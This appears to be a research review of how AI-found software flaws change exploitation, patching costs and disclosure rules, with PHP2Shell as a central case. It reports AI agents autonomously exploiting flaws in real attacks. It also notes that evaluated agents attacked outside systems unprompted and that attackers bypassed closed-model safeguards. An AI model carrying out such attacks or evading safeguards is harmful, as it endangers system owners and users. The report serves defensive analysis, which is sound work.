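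The 1.3% is the share of flaws found with AI that attackers have exploited, with or without AI, and it is about the same as for other flaws. It doesn't measure how often attackers use AI, because they can also use an agent to exploit a flaw that a human found. With only fourteen cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and attackers may still exploit some of the other flaws.

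### Attacks that involved AI

An AI agent from the company Hacktron AI discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software without human help. Greig reports that Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more within seven. Google thinks attackers may be using language models to study fixes and announcements, but the six groups could also have moved that quickly by copying a public exploit.

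More direct evidence comes from November 2026. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system called exploit_agent, which left conspicuous traces because its operators had chosen speed over stealth. The system exploited flaws that already had fixes, according to *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026). It therefore did in real attacks roughly what Anthropic and Epoch AI had tested in the laboratory.

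"Russian-speaking" is a fairly weak attribution because it describes the operators' language and doesn't name a group or a government. Agents under evaluation had already attacked outside systems by themselves in July, but this was the first time that criminals or spies had set one up to do so.

The case probably isn't unique. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes state-backed and criminal groups increasingly adopting multi-agent systems. Google has a commercial interest in this message, and its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) uses the findings to promote Google's own AI security product. But Google also investigates many intrusions, so it is better placed than most to notice such systems.

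PHP2Shell shows how unreliable early accounts can be. The PHP developers announced the fixes on 20 October and released them the next day, when attackers were already exploiting the flaws, according to Silcock. Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, then reported that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government agency. It said an AI agent appeared to have done much of the work inside, reaching password data within two hours. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026) reports that Unit 42 later withdrew its claim that the attackers had entered through these flaws, because it couldn't confirm how they had got in. The signs of an AI agent remain, but they concern what happened after the break-in.

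The same article describes a suspected North Korean campaign that was probing 216 selected servers for the PHP flaws. The security company CYFIRMA attributes the campaign with moderate confidence to an operator linked to the Lazarus Group. The article gives no indication that the campaign needed AI.

Some critics think PHP2Shell was overblown. Silcock cites an argument that AI-written exploits often depend on the target already having some other weakness, so an exploit for widely installed software may not work reliably against most copies of it. Attackers did use the flaws against some products, including Palo Alto Networks' own.

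### Are defenders coping?

The most optimistic explanation for the modest change in the records is that defenders are repairing flaws before attackers can use them. Garrity, of VulnCheck, thinks frontier models currently help defenders more than attackers. Of more than 23,000 findings from Anthropic's Project Glasswing, 126 had led to published CVE records by the time of VulnCheck's report, and attackers had exploited one of those. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) sees a sign that the system was working even in the strain on security staff after "Black October", the month of PHP2Shell and several other serious flaws.

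This may be true of companies that find their own flaws and update their users automatically, but it is hard to believe of everyone else. Verizon's yearly study of data breaches found that organisations had fully remediated only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, though these are the flaws they have most reason to fix. According to Hive Security's summary of Verizon's 2026 report, exploiting vulnerabilities has also become the most common way into an organisation and played a part in 31% of breaches.

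"Fully remediated" is a demanding standard. A company that updates 990 of its 1,000 servers has not met it, even though it has removed most of the risk, though an attacker may need only one of the remaining ten. Slow patching long predates AI agents, so it can't explain why attacks haven't risen further, and if anything it makes the modest rise more surprising.

### Are attackers not yet using AI at scale?

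The timing supports the second explanation. VulnCheck's figures end in June 2026 and Google's in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Before then, attackers who wanted a model to write difficult exploits reliably mostly had to get around the safeguards on a closed one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, so most of the published record covers a period when few attackers had tools as good as those in Anthropic's test.

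Attackers may also have had little need for them. A group that can already break into plenty of organisations with old exploits or stolen passwords has no urgent reason to build a new system. Even with an exploit for Firefox or Windows, a group still needs targets and a way to collect money.

If this explanation is right, the number of exploited flaws should rise noticeably in the months after August 2026, especially flaws whose fixes were published only hours or days earlier. The attacks Google described in November are consistent with that, but one well-documented system doesn't establish a trend.

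### Do the catalogues miss the attacks?

Catalogues of exploited flaws list each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one organisation or ten thousand, so AI could greatly increase the number of victims without adding an entry. The catalogues also don't record whether an attacker used AI, and a finished exploit may not show who or what wrote it. Google acknowledges that its zero-day counts may not include every attack.

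Attackers can deliberately make detection harder. CYFIRMA says the suspected North Korean campaign scanned slowly and abandoned its machines at the first sign of blocking, so that it would be unlikely to set off ordinary alarms.

This explanation works well for espionage but poorly for mass exploitation. When an attack hits thousands of unrelated organisations, any of them might notice it, and criminals who demand money have to tell their victims. Cl0p's campaign became public within days. If agents had been causing several such campaigns a month in early 2026, at least one of CISA, Google and VulnCheck would probably have noticed.

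The second explanation therefore seems the most important. Some targeted attacks probably went unrecorded, and good defences probably explain the lack of mass attacks on products such as Chrome. But most organisations were still slow to install fixes, and it would be risky for them to treat a quiet first half of 2026 as proof that the delay is safe.

### Defences

Some organisations are trying to install fixes faster. In September 2026, CISA gave US agencies three days to repair a GitLab flaw with the maximum severity score (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). That deadline is demanding for an organisation with thousands of machines. Even Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that automates updates, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices and forces a restart only on day 11, Xiao and colleagues note. Mythos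 Preview had finished all eight Windows exploits well before that.

Software makers can shorten the first part of the patch gap. For the Firefox fixes in Anthropic's test, the median time from public code to release was 19 days. Firefox and Chrome now both ship updates every week, which is a large improvement. But GLM-5.3's fastest attack took only 12 hours, so a fix published early in the week could still give attackers several days before the update ships. Ament and colleagues suggest keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. For open-source projects, this would prevent outsiders from reviewing or testing the fixes before then.

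Hospitals and factories often run devices that can't be updated quickly, because they can take them offline only at fixed times or because only the manufacturer may change them. Operators can sometimes protect these devices by removing one of the other conditions for mass exploitation, usually attackers' ability to reach the device remotely. The PHP2Shell attacks on Palo Alto Networks' products targeted management pages that customers had left open to the internet, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026). A customer who had restricted access to those pages would have been much safer even before installing the fix.

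Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the strength of their evidence. Established practices of secure design had the most support, while defences that rely on language models had been measured the least. Nobody has had long to test these newer defences, so the limited evidence doesn't mean they are ineffective.

One such practice is writing software in a memory-safe language such as Rust. If the picture library's parser were in ordinary Rust, the oversized copy would normally stop the program with an error instead of overwriting memory. The crash might be a nuisance, but an attacker couldn't use it to take over the machine. Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical components to such languages and adding protections that block whole classes of exploit, because these measures work even against undiscovered flaws. Rewriting old software takes years, though, and can introduce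 new mistakes.

Another is to build defences in layers, so that an attacker needs more than one flaw. Firefox handles web pages in a sandbox, a part of the program with very limited access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that an attacker who finds a way out of the sandbox still needs a separate flaw to take control inside it. GLM-5.3 got through Firefox's layers, but it needed another flaw besides the one in the published fix, and Mozilla could make the attack harder by repairing that flaw too.

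## What automated discovery costs, and whom the costs favour

An attacker and a maintainer can run the same model on the same code, but their costs differ. The attacker needs one flaw and a working exploit, while the maintainer has to rule out false reports, fix every serious flaw and get the fixes to users. Most published cost figures cover little beyond the search, so they reflect the attacker's costs better than the maintainer's.

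### What the published prices include

DARPA gives a price for the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, and OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* gives the cost of a search of the Linux kernel. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, worked out a cost range for Anthropic's search with Claude Mythos Preview. The last row of the table covers a bonus round after DARPA's competition. Cybersecurity Dive reports that DARPA offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to find and fix flaws in real software, and that they had found 83 by March 2026.

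| Campaign | Price | What it buys | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's final, 2025 | $152 | One successful task | Two years of development, probably some computing |
| Anthropic's search, 2026 | At most $417 to $833 | One reported finding | Checking, duplicates, maintainers' time |
| OpenAI's search, 2026 | About $1,280 | One distinct flaw, with an exploit and a draft patch | Development, staff, maintainers' time |
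| DARPA's bonus round, 2025–2026 | At most $16,900 | One flaw in real software, including the team's work with maintainers | Maintainers' time |

The price rises with the amount of work it covers, although the targets also differed in difficulty.

DARPA compares its cost of $152 per task with bug bounties of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars, but a task was not equivalent to a flaw. According to the slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, a success could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on a static-analysis report or a bundle of these. The final round cost $359,000 in total, including $82,000 for language models, or about $5,000 for each of the 54 planted and 18 real flaws. A single system might cost less per flaw, since up to seven systems paid to find the same one.

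Still, $152 looks too low. At that price, $359,000 would have paid for about 2,360 successes, but there would have been only 2,016 if all seven systems had succeeded at all four kinds of task for all 72 flaws. The $152 figure probably omits much of the cost of computing other than the models. On the other hand, the teams had little reason to economise. Theori, one of the finalists, explains that the organisers provided a fixed budget and that spending did not affect the score.

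The thousand runs in Anthropic's campaign cost less than $20,000 in total and produced "several dozen" findings, which Pesoli and colleagues take to mean 24 to 48. The run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the cost of finding the flaw should include the other runs too.

OpenAI found 948 flaws in the Linux kernel in one run that cost $1.2 million at its API prices. That price includes failed attempts within the run but presumably not earlier trials. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* that a third of the flaws were already under public discussion. The run cost about $1,900 for each of the others. The model is unreleased, so nobody else can yet buy the same search (Kovacs, 2026, *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*).

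Lbath and colleagues combine several such prices in a chart of falling costs. One of their sources, a June 2026 report by the company RunSybil, describes spending $600 to reproduce top results from DARPA's competition with generally available models. Pesoli and colleagues point out that finding a known flaw again can be much easier than finding it the first time, because knowing where to look removes most of the search.

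There is no good published price for an accepted patch. Dividing the cost of DARPA's final by the 54 flaws the systems patched gives about $6,650. But that figure includes the full cost of searching for flaws, and most of the patches were for planted flaws, so no maintainer had to accept them. The chart's other two sources on patches are company reports. 1Password warns that models often write defective patches for complex new flaws, and Endor Labs warns that better models are making patch review more expensive.

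Lbath and colleagues project that costs will soon fall at a steady rate of 4.7-fold a year, a figure they take from Epoch AI's work on the price of a given level of AI performance. At that rate, OpenAI's $1,280 cost would fall to about $270 after one year, but the cost of a maintainer's time won't fall nearly as fast.

### How precision decides who pays

Suppose that each report costs $10 to produce and $150 to triage, and that each real flaw costs $1,000 to fix. These numbers are invented. The cost per fixed flaw is:

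(search cost + triage cost) / precision + repair cost

Dividing by precision spreads the cost of the false reports over the real ones. At 5% precision, someone has to produce and triage 20 reports to get one real flaw.

| Cost per fixed flaw | Precision of 5% | Precision of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Search | $200 | $11 |
| Triage | $3,000 | $167 |
| Repair | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $4,200 | About $1,180 |

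Triage makes up most of the total cost when precision is 5%, but at 90% precision repair makes up 85% of it, and making the search free would save only $11.

When precision is low, who pays also depends on who triages the reports. At 5% precision, a finder who forwards every report spends $200 per real flaw, and the maintainer spends $4,000. If the finder triages the reports first, the finder spends $3,200 and the maintainer spends little more than the $1,000 for the fix. The total hardly changes, but the finder, who chose to search, now pays most of it. Pesoli and colleagues want companies that scan open-source software to triage their reports before sending them, and to include a tested patch with each one.

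Real campaigns have fallen between these two levels of precision. In early 2026 Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 Firefox reports from Claude Opus 4.6, and 22 turned out to be vulnerabilities, a precision of about 20%. Pesoli and colleagues estimate that an expert would take half an hour to two hours to check each report, at $100 to $250 an hour, which comes to between $255 and $2,545 per vulnerability. This is only illustrative, but it suggests that checking can cost as much as the search.

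The answer also depends on what the maintainer counts as a success. In curl's batch of 45 findings, 41 were real problems but only 5 were vulnerabilities. At the invented prices, each fixed vulnerability would cost about $2,440, though the ordinary bugs were presumably worth fixing too. Better models alone may not solve this. Trail of Bits' *GPT-5.5-Cyber built a zlib fuzzing lab in a day* (2026) describes impressive technical work by one model, but adds that models in general struggle to judge which findings are serious enough to report.

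Repair accounts for most of the total cost only if the search is cheap. OpenAI's search cost more per flaw than the $1,000 assumed here for a fix, so finding flaws may still be a large part of the total for a target as hard as the Linux kernel.

### Has the scarcity moved from finding to fixing?

For years the most visible prices in this field were for attacks. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days, because few people could find such flaws and turn them into reliable exploits. Language models make it much cheaper to read unfamiliar code, write tests and draft reports. Pesoli and colleagues argue that as suspected flaws become plentiful, the scarce resource becomes the time of the people who check them, review the patches and ship the releases. They therefore propose judging a discovery campaign by how many accepted fixes it yields per hour of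 maintainers' time.

An early attempt to price these tasks pointed the other way. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, took 40 flaws from 25 real systems for which companies had paid bounties of $10 to $30,485. Agents had to detect an unspecified flaw, exploit a flaw that was described to them, or patch one. They had three attempts at each task. The table shows success rates and the model cost of all 40 tasks for three of the eight agents:

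| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5%, $123 | 47.5%, $34 | 90%, $45 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5%, $185 | 57.5%, $40 | 87.5%, $82 |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5%, $203 | 67.5%, $63 | 60%, $66 |

Codex detected five flaws for about $25 each and patched 36 for $1.25 each. Finding a flaw therefore cost about 20 times as much as patching one. The bounties for the five flaws came to $3,720, about 30 times the cost of detecting them, but that cost excludes the work of preparing each system, which took people up to tens of hours.

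The results also show that the balance between attack and defence depends on the software around a model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Code was better at patching and the custom agent was better at exploiting, perhaps because Claude Code has special tools for editing code.

Agents have since become far better at finding flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports on tests by the security company Forescout. In 2025, 55% of models failed its basic vulnerability research tasks, but in 2026 all 50 models it tested completed them, and half could write working exploits.

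BountyBench's cheap patches challenge Pesoli and colleagues less than they seem to. A patch counted as a success if it stopped one known exploit and the software still passed its tests. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch might break something else or leave part of the flaw in place. Nobody had to review, release or install the patches, which are the steps Pesoli and colleagues consider scarce.

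The Linux kernel provides evidence on both sides. In July 2026 its developers published 432 CVE records in two days. SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026) reports no solution that would suit everyone. Jan Schaumann of Akamai, a large internet company, thought assessing each flaw separately was becoming impractical and suggested updating all machines weekly instead. By September, maintainers described themselves as "completely overwhelmed", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

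Two months later, one part of the kernel, BPF, had received more AI-written fixes than bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. BPF is one component of an unusually well-staffed project, but its experience suggests that a shortage of people to write fixes may not last.

In *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), the independent researcher Sistany argues that cheaper patches won't remove the bottleneck, because the expensive work is checking for side effects, adapting the fix to older versions, scheduling a release and waiting for customers to upgrade. Sistany concedes that no breakdown of these costs has been published, so the claim remains to be tested.

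Data on patch installation partly supports this. Sistany notes that, according to Verizon, the share of known exploited vulnerabilities that were fully repaired fell from 38% in 2024 to 26% in 2025. Over the same period, according to the security company Qualys, the number of cases to repair grew by 78%, while the median time to close a case stayed at nine days. Security teams worked about as quickly as before but reached a smaller share of the cases.

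The bottleneck does seem to have moved, mainly to review and patch installation. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Refocuses Cybersecurity Efforts on Patching Over Discovery* reports that OpenAI now considers deploying patches a more pressing problem than finding flaws. OpenAI offers tools for this work, so it isn't a neutral source.

### What attackers gain

An attacker can stop after finding one usable flaw. At the invented prices and 5% precision, finding that flaw costs $3,200, and the attacker never pays to repair it. If the program has 20 such flaws, its maintainer has to fix all of them, and users who are slow to update stay exposed even after the fixes are released.

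Cheap discovery also makes small targets worth attacking. According to Sistany, the computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that most software was never well protected, and that attackers left it alone because experts' hours were scarce and better spent on valuable targets. If a search costs a few dollars, attackers no longer have that reason to ignore a small shop's website. There are signs that this is happening. Lbath and colleagues cite a September 2026 report by the company Gambit Security on agents breaking into hundreds of online retailers, few of which would have been worth a week of an expert's time, for $25 a target.

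Unfixed flaws also give attackers an opportunity. Sistany argues that companies fix the cheap ones first and postpone those that would require redesigning part of the product, which are often more valuable to an attacker. Sistany acknowledges that this pattern has exceptions. The picture library's missing length check, for example, is cheap to fix and very useful to an attacker. A company's list of confirmed but unfixed flaws is also worth stealing, because the thief doesn't have to find or triage them.

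Attackers can also break in without discovering a new flaw, by studying a published fix, buying a stolen password or tricking an employee. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives an extreme example: if attackers could earn more by using their computers to mine bitcoin, they would stop looking for flaws. Cheaper discovery therefore changes attackers' behaviour only where it makes finding new flaws a better option than the alternatives.

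### What defenders gain

The owner of a program has its source code, its tests and people who know how it is meant to work, and can also release fixes. These advantages are largest for commercial software, since anyone can read open-source code.

Software owners seem to have gained more from automated discovery than outsiders who report what they find. Owners' CVE records for their own software rose 2.8-fold in 2026, while third parties' records rose 1.6-fold, reversing a trend since 2022 in which third parties' records had grown faster. Attackers don't file CVE records, so this comparison can't show how much they gained.

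Early access to new models also gives defenders a short advantage. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 only four months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's own comparison on browser-engine flaws, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. Defenders had those four months to search their most exposed code, and they benefited only if they repaired what they found and users installed the fixes.

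The defender's greatest advantage is that one fix can protect everyone. If 100,000 people use a program, a $1,180 fix costs about a cent per user, and it can make an attacker's investment in an exploit worthless. This advantage is much smaller for a volunteer project whose code is used in hundreds of other products than for a browser that updates itself, because the volunteer pays for the fix but can't control when those products adopt it.

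Cheap discovery therefore seems to favour well-funded vendors over attackers, and attackers over organisations that can't repair or update quickly. Whether the vendors keep this advantage depends on how many flaws remain undiscovered.

### Are flaws sparse or plentiful?

The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote in 2014 that if flaws are sparse, each fix leaves attackers noticeably less to find, but if flaws are plentiful, attackers can use another.

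Suppose a maintainer fixes 18 flaws. If the program had 20, only two remain, and finding one might take ten times as much searching as before. A flaw that cost an attacker $3,200 to find could now cost $32,000. If the program had 20,000, 99.9% of them remain and the attacker's costs barely change, even though the maintainer spent the same amount.

In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear sign that the supply of flaws in mature software was running out. He doubted that looking for them was worthwhile, since removing one flaw when many remain barely reduces the danger. A year later, Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter found that vulnerability reports for OpenBSD were declining. Both results could be right, because OpenBSD's developers put unusual effort into security.

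As of 2026, people disagree about whether the surge in reported flaws will end once agents have searched the existing code. Daniel Stenberg of curl and other doubters argue that fixing one bug at a time won't eventually make software secure. Lbath and colleagues sketch a scenario in which reports peak and then halve every 10 to 24 months, but they chose the peak date to match the optimists' forecasts, so the scenario isn't independent evidence that the surge will end.

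The overlap between separate searches can help estimate how many flaws a program has. If two agents each find 100 flaws at random in a program that has 300, they will have about 33 in common. If the program has 10,000, they will have about one in common. People were already discussing a third of OpenAI's kernel flaws, which suggests that the supply is fairly small. A recent change to the kernel's reporting rules also suggests this, since Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, attributes the change to AI tools finding the same bugs so quickly.

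Because agents are built on similar models, they search in similar places rather than at random, and may keep finding the same easy flaws while thousands of harder ones remain. A better model could then start another surge of discoveries. Developers also keep adding flaws as they write new code. Flaws that are sparse for today's agents might therefore be plentiful for next year's, and we can't rule this out from the overlap in what agents find.

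If the supply of flaws is small and new code adds little to it, defenders should gain over time. They can pay for one expensive search, repair what it finds, and leave attackers with a much harder job. If flaws are plentiful, faster repair only keeps maintainers busy, and preventing whole types of flaw is the better investment. Google did this with Android by writing new code in memory-safe languages. Lbath and colleagues report that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025.

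Chlipala favours mathematical proofs that a program can't fail in a particular way, and models are making these cheaper too. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had proved that 239 entry points in 123 software libraries can't crash, but only for inputs up to a limited size.

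## Rules for disclosing flaws that AI has found

An embargo makes sense when nobody else is likely to find the flaw before the maintainer fixes it, because secrecy then does users little harm and keeps attackers from getting a description of the flaw. If others are likely to find it first, an attacker may already be using it while the people at risk know nothing about it. Automated discovery has probably made this more likely, but nobody knows by how much.

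### How often two people find the same flaw

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the research institute RAND, gives the best-known estimate of how often other people rediscover a zero-day. In a privately held stockpile, other people had found and published about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. According to Defense Daily, the study covered more than 200 flaws, which took an average of 6.9 years to become public.

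Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris found a much higher figure the same year. According to Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), 15% to 20% of the flaws in their data had a second, independent finder within a year. For Android, the share reached 20% within 90 days.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. RAND counted a second discovery only if it became public, so it missed any attacker who found a flaw and kept it secret. The higher estimate includes Android and Chrome, which many people search for flaws. The estimates also depend on the period measured, as Herr and Ablon pointed out in their joint talk, *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*.

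To see what the rates mean for an embargo, suppose that rediscovery happens at a constant rate. At 5.7% a year, 94.3% of flaws get through a year without a second finder, so the share that someone finds again within t days is:

1 − 0.943^(t/365)

Over 90 days, that comes to about 1.4%. At ten times the rate, the exponent is ten times as large and the result is about 13.5%.

| Assumed rate | 14-day embargo | 90-day embargo | 120-day embargo |
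|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's estimate, 5.7% a year | 0.2% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Herr and colleagues' upper figure, 20% a year | 0.9% | 5.4% | 7.1% |
| Ten times RAND's rate | 2.2% | 13.5% | 17.5% |
| A hundred times RAND's rate | 20% | 76% | 85% |

The last two rows are only illustrations. The present rate is unknown, and both estimates date from before language models could find flaws.

The rate probably isn't constant either. A constant rate fitted to Android's first 90 days would give about 26% at 120 days, but the actual figure was just above 21%. Maintainers may have fixed many of the flaws by then, or second finders may tend to arrive early because something draws several people to the same code at once. *Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017), an earlier version of the paper with the higher estimate, gives the example of Heartbleed, which was in OpenSSL for three years before two teams found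 it within days of each other. If second finders do arrive early, shortening an embargo prevents fewer collisions than the table suggests.

Even a low rediscovery rate adds up when agents report flaws in bulk. Someone who reports 1,000 flaws on one day should expect others to find about 14 of them within 90 days at RAND's rate, and about 135 at ten times that rate. Many of these second finders will file a duplicate report. The danger to users depends on how many are attackers, which these rates don't measure.

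### The PHP collision

The two PHP2Shell flaws strained an embargo close to its limit. The dates below come from the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), Moussouris's *PHP2Shell* (2026) and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 August | The security company Calif reports the first flaw, and OpenAI separately reports the same cause |
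| 24 August | Wiz, another security company, reports it too |
| 18 September | OpenAI sends further ways to attack it |
| 17 October | First known attempts to exploit the flaws |
| 20 October | The CVE identifiers leak, PHP brings its release forward by a day, and Calif posts a video of its exploit by mistake |
| 21 October, 07:41 UTC | Chainguard, which distributes ready-to-run software, ships the fix to its users |
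| 21 October, later that day | PHP releases the fix |

The reports came in August and September, although Lbath and colleagues describe three parties reporting the same flaw within six weeks in October. The three parties were not all unconnected, since Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme. Wiz, which reported 13 days after Calif, is probably the clearest case of a separate finder.

A fourth team may have needed only a hint to find the same flaws. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that after one of the researchers mentioned a coming PHP bug, his team found them that night with a frontier model. The account is Lorenc's own and supports his defence of shipping the fix early. If it is accurate, a finder can give away a flaw just by naming the software. Moussouris, who helped to coordinate a multi-company disclosure in 2008, draws that conclusion and adds that every extra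 finder is another party who might leak.

It isn't clear how the first attackers learned of the flaws. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the release. The attacker could have found the flaw independently or heard about it from someone inside the embargo. A shorter embargo would help in both cases, but telling fewer people about the flaw during the embargo would help only with leaks.

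Lorenc's rule is to respect an embargo unless there is evidence of attacks. Chainguard had received the patch in advance, as distributors usually do, and shipped it more than six hours before the planned release. The PHP Foundation objected that attackers could now study the compiled fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it (Greig, 2026, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*). The foundation had also found no working public exploit. Barnes (2026, *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*) argues that the exploit reports Lorenc relied on are unconvincing.

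Amazon's record suggests that Lorenc was right that attackers had started, but that doesn't mean Chainguard should have acted alone. Its users gained a few hours, but everyone else was at greater risk during that time. An agreement in August on what evidence would end the embargo, and who would decide, could have avoided much of the dispute.

The embargo still did some good. PHP had 67 days before the first known attempt, and the fix was available when mass attacks began. Hundreds of websites went offline, but Whittaker (2026) judged in *PHP had a rough week for security* that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted.

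### New rules at Linux, curl and Project Zero

Lbath and colleagues report that the Linux kernel's developers now ask people to treat any bug they find with a language model as public. Bachmeyer had argued for the same rule on the oss-security list. The rule spares the developers from keeping hundreds of bugs secret.

Dahlman made a good case against the idea in that discussion. Dropping the embargo leaves just as many flaws to repair and adds interruptions, so maintainers may work more slowly. Dahlman would reserve emergency work for real emergencies.

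The Linux rule also applies no matter how hard a flaw was to find, and a finder who wants an embargo can get around the rule by not mentioning the model.

Curl's policy of handling only minor flaws in public draws the line by severity instead, which avoids having to know how anyone found them.

Project Zero's trial of naming affected products within about a week is meant to give companies that build the affected code into their own products time to prepare to adopt the fix.

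Those companies often learn of a fix late, so the warning is useful. But the PHP case suggests that the warning may have become riskier. The name of a small image library narrows a search far more than the name PHP does, and an attacker with an agent could start searching the library the same day. There is no public evidence that anyone has used Project Zero's list to find a flaw this way. The team could test the risk by giving agents only the product names and measuring how often they find the reported flaws.

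### The AI labs' policies for their own findings

AI labs are now among the largest finders of software flaws, and their published disclosure policies differ mainly in their deadlines. Google's Big Sleep uses the same 90-day deadline as Project Zero and joined Project Zero's trial of early announcements. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it committed to publishing details within 135 days of reporting a flaw, including 45 days for users to install a fix. OpenAI's June 2025 policy set no fixed deadline by default.

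An open-ended deadline suits maintainers who face a hard repair, but it can also lead to long delays. After the 2024 audit, work on PHP2Shell stalled for months at a time because every possible fix had drawbacks and the team worked by consensus. The flaw became the top priority only when Calif showed that it was exploitable. A deadline in 2024 might have made the team decide sooner, but it might also have led to a bad decision.

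Unlike other finders, a lab that finds flaws with an unreleased model knows roughly when it will offer that model to the public, after which many more people can repeat the search. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was about four months, so a 90-day embargo that began with the first searches would have ended about a month before a comparable model became freely available. If the next gap is two months, the same embargo will be too long. Labs could tie their deadlines to this gap, at least for their own releases.

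### Options for changing the rules

Five proposals come up repeatedly, and most of them suit some projects much better than others.

#### Shorter embargoes

If flaws were rediscovered at ten times the rate RAND estimated, cutting an embargo from 90 days to 14 would reduce the chance that someone else finds the flaw during the embargo from 13.5% to 2.2%. The shorter embargo helps users only if a fix is ready when it ends. Otherwise, disclosure turns a small chance that an attacker knows about the flaw into near certainty.

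PHP's developers needed 71 days, eventually working through weekends and around the clock. At least one of their fixes was incomplete, and they had to repair it in November (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*). Another PHP flaw became public without a fix two days after the October release. PHP did not plan an emergency patch (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*), and users waited about four weeks for a fix (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*).

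A 30-day disclosure deadline could work for Chrome, since its developers typically fix AI-reported flaws in under a month and the browser updates itself. Barnes (2026) explains in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that fixes take longer to reach servers that run PHP. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's Talos team that about half of vulnerable PHP systems might not receive a patch. A shorter deadline therefore makes sense for products that can be fixed and updated quickly, but not for all software.

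#### Immediate publication of minor flaws

Publishing minor flaws immediately saves maintainers the work of keeping them secret, lets outsiders help, and shows finders what others have already reported. This saves a lot of work for a project such as curl, where most findings are minor.

This policy is risky because the maintainer may mistake a serious flaw for a minor one. PHP's developers did not recognise in 2024 how serious PHP2Shell was. If they had published the flaw then, attackers could have worked on it for two years, but more people might also have pushed for a fix. The policy is safest when a project can fix minor flaws within days of publishing them, before anyone has time to find a more harmful use for them.

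#### A fix with each report

Lbath and colleagues, like Pesoli and colleagues, say that people who use language models to find flaws should confirm each flaw and propose a fix, which would move some of the work from the maintainer to the finder.

A proposed fix would have done little for PHP's developers, who already had several. Each would have broken existing software, given attackers a new way to crash servers, or required changes to many extensions. Choosing among them took knowledge of PHP and its users that an outside finder was unlikely to have. It is worth asking for a proposed fix when the repair is simple, as in the picture library, but a rule that rejected every report without one would exclude reports of some of the most serious flaws.

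#### Limits on bulk reporting

Maintainers fix a far smaller share of reports when the reports arrive in bulk, and a disclosure deadline makes this problem worse. If a finder sends 500 reports on one day with a 90-day deadline for each, the finder is in effect threatening to publish hundreds of unfixed flaws.

Work accumulates quickly for PHP's security team. Between July and mid-October, the team published 15 CVE records and worked through more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), a team member reads each report and tries to reproduce it before giving a verdict.

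The best argument against a limit is that the flaws exist whether or not anyone reports them. A finder who confirms 500 and sends 50 leaves the maintainer unaware of the other 450, and may choose the wrong 50. As a reasonable compromise, the finder could send a short ranked list of all the flaws, provide full reports at the pace the maintainer asks for, and start each deadline when the full report arrives. The finder should report serious flaws first, regardless of the queue.

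#### Naming the tool

Lbath and colleagues recommend that records name the tool that found each flaw. Researchers could then measure how often similar tools find the same flaws, which is the figure missing from the embargo calculation. Knowing the tool would also help maintainers judge how urgent a report is, especially if the finder included what the search cost.

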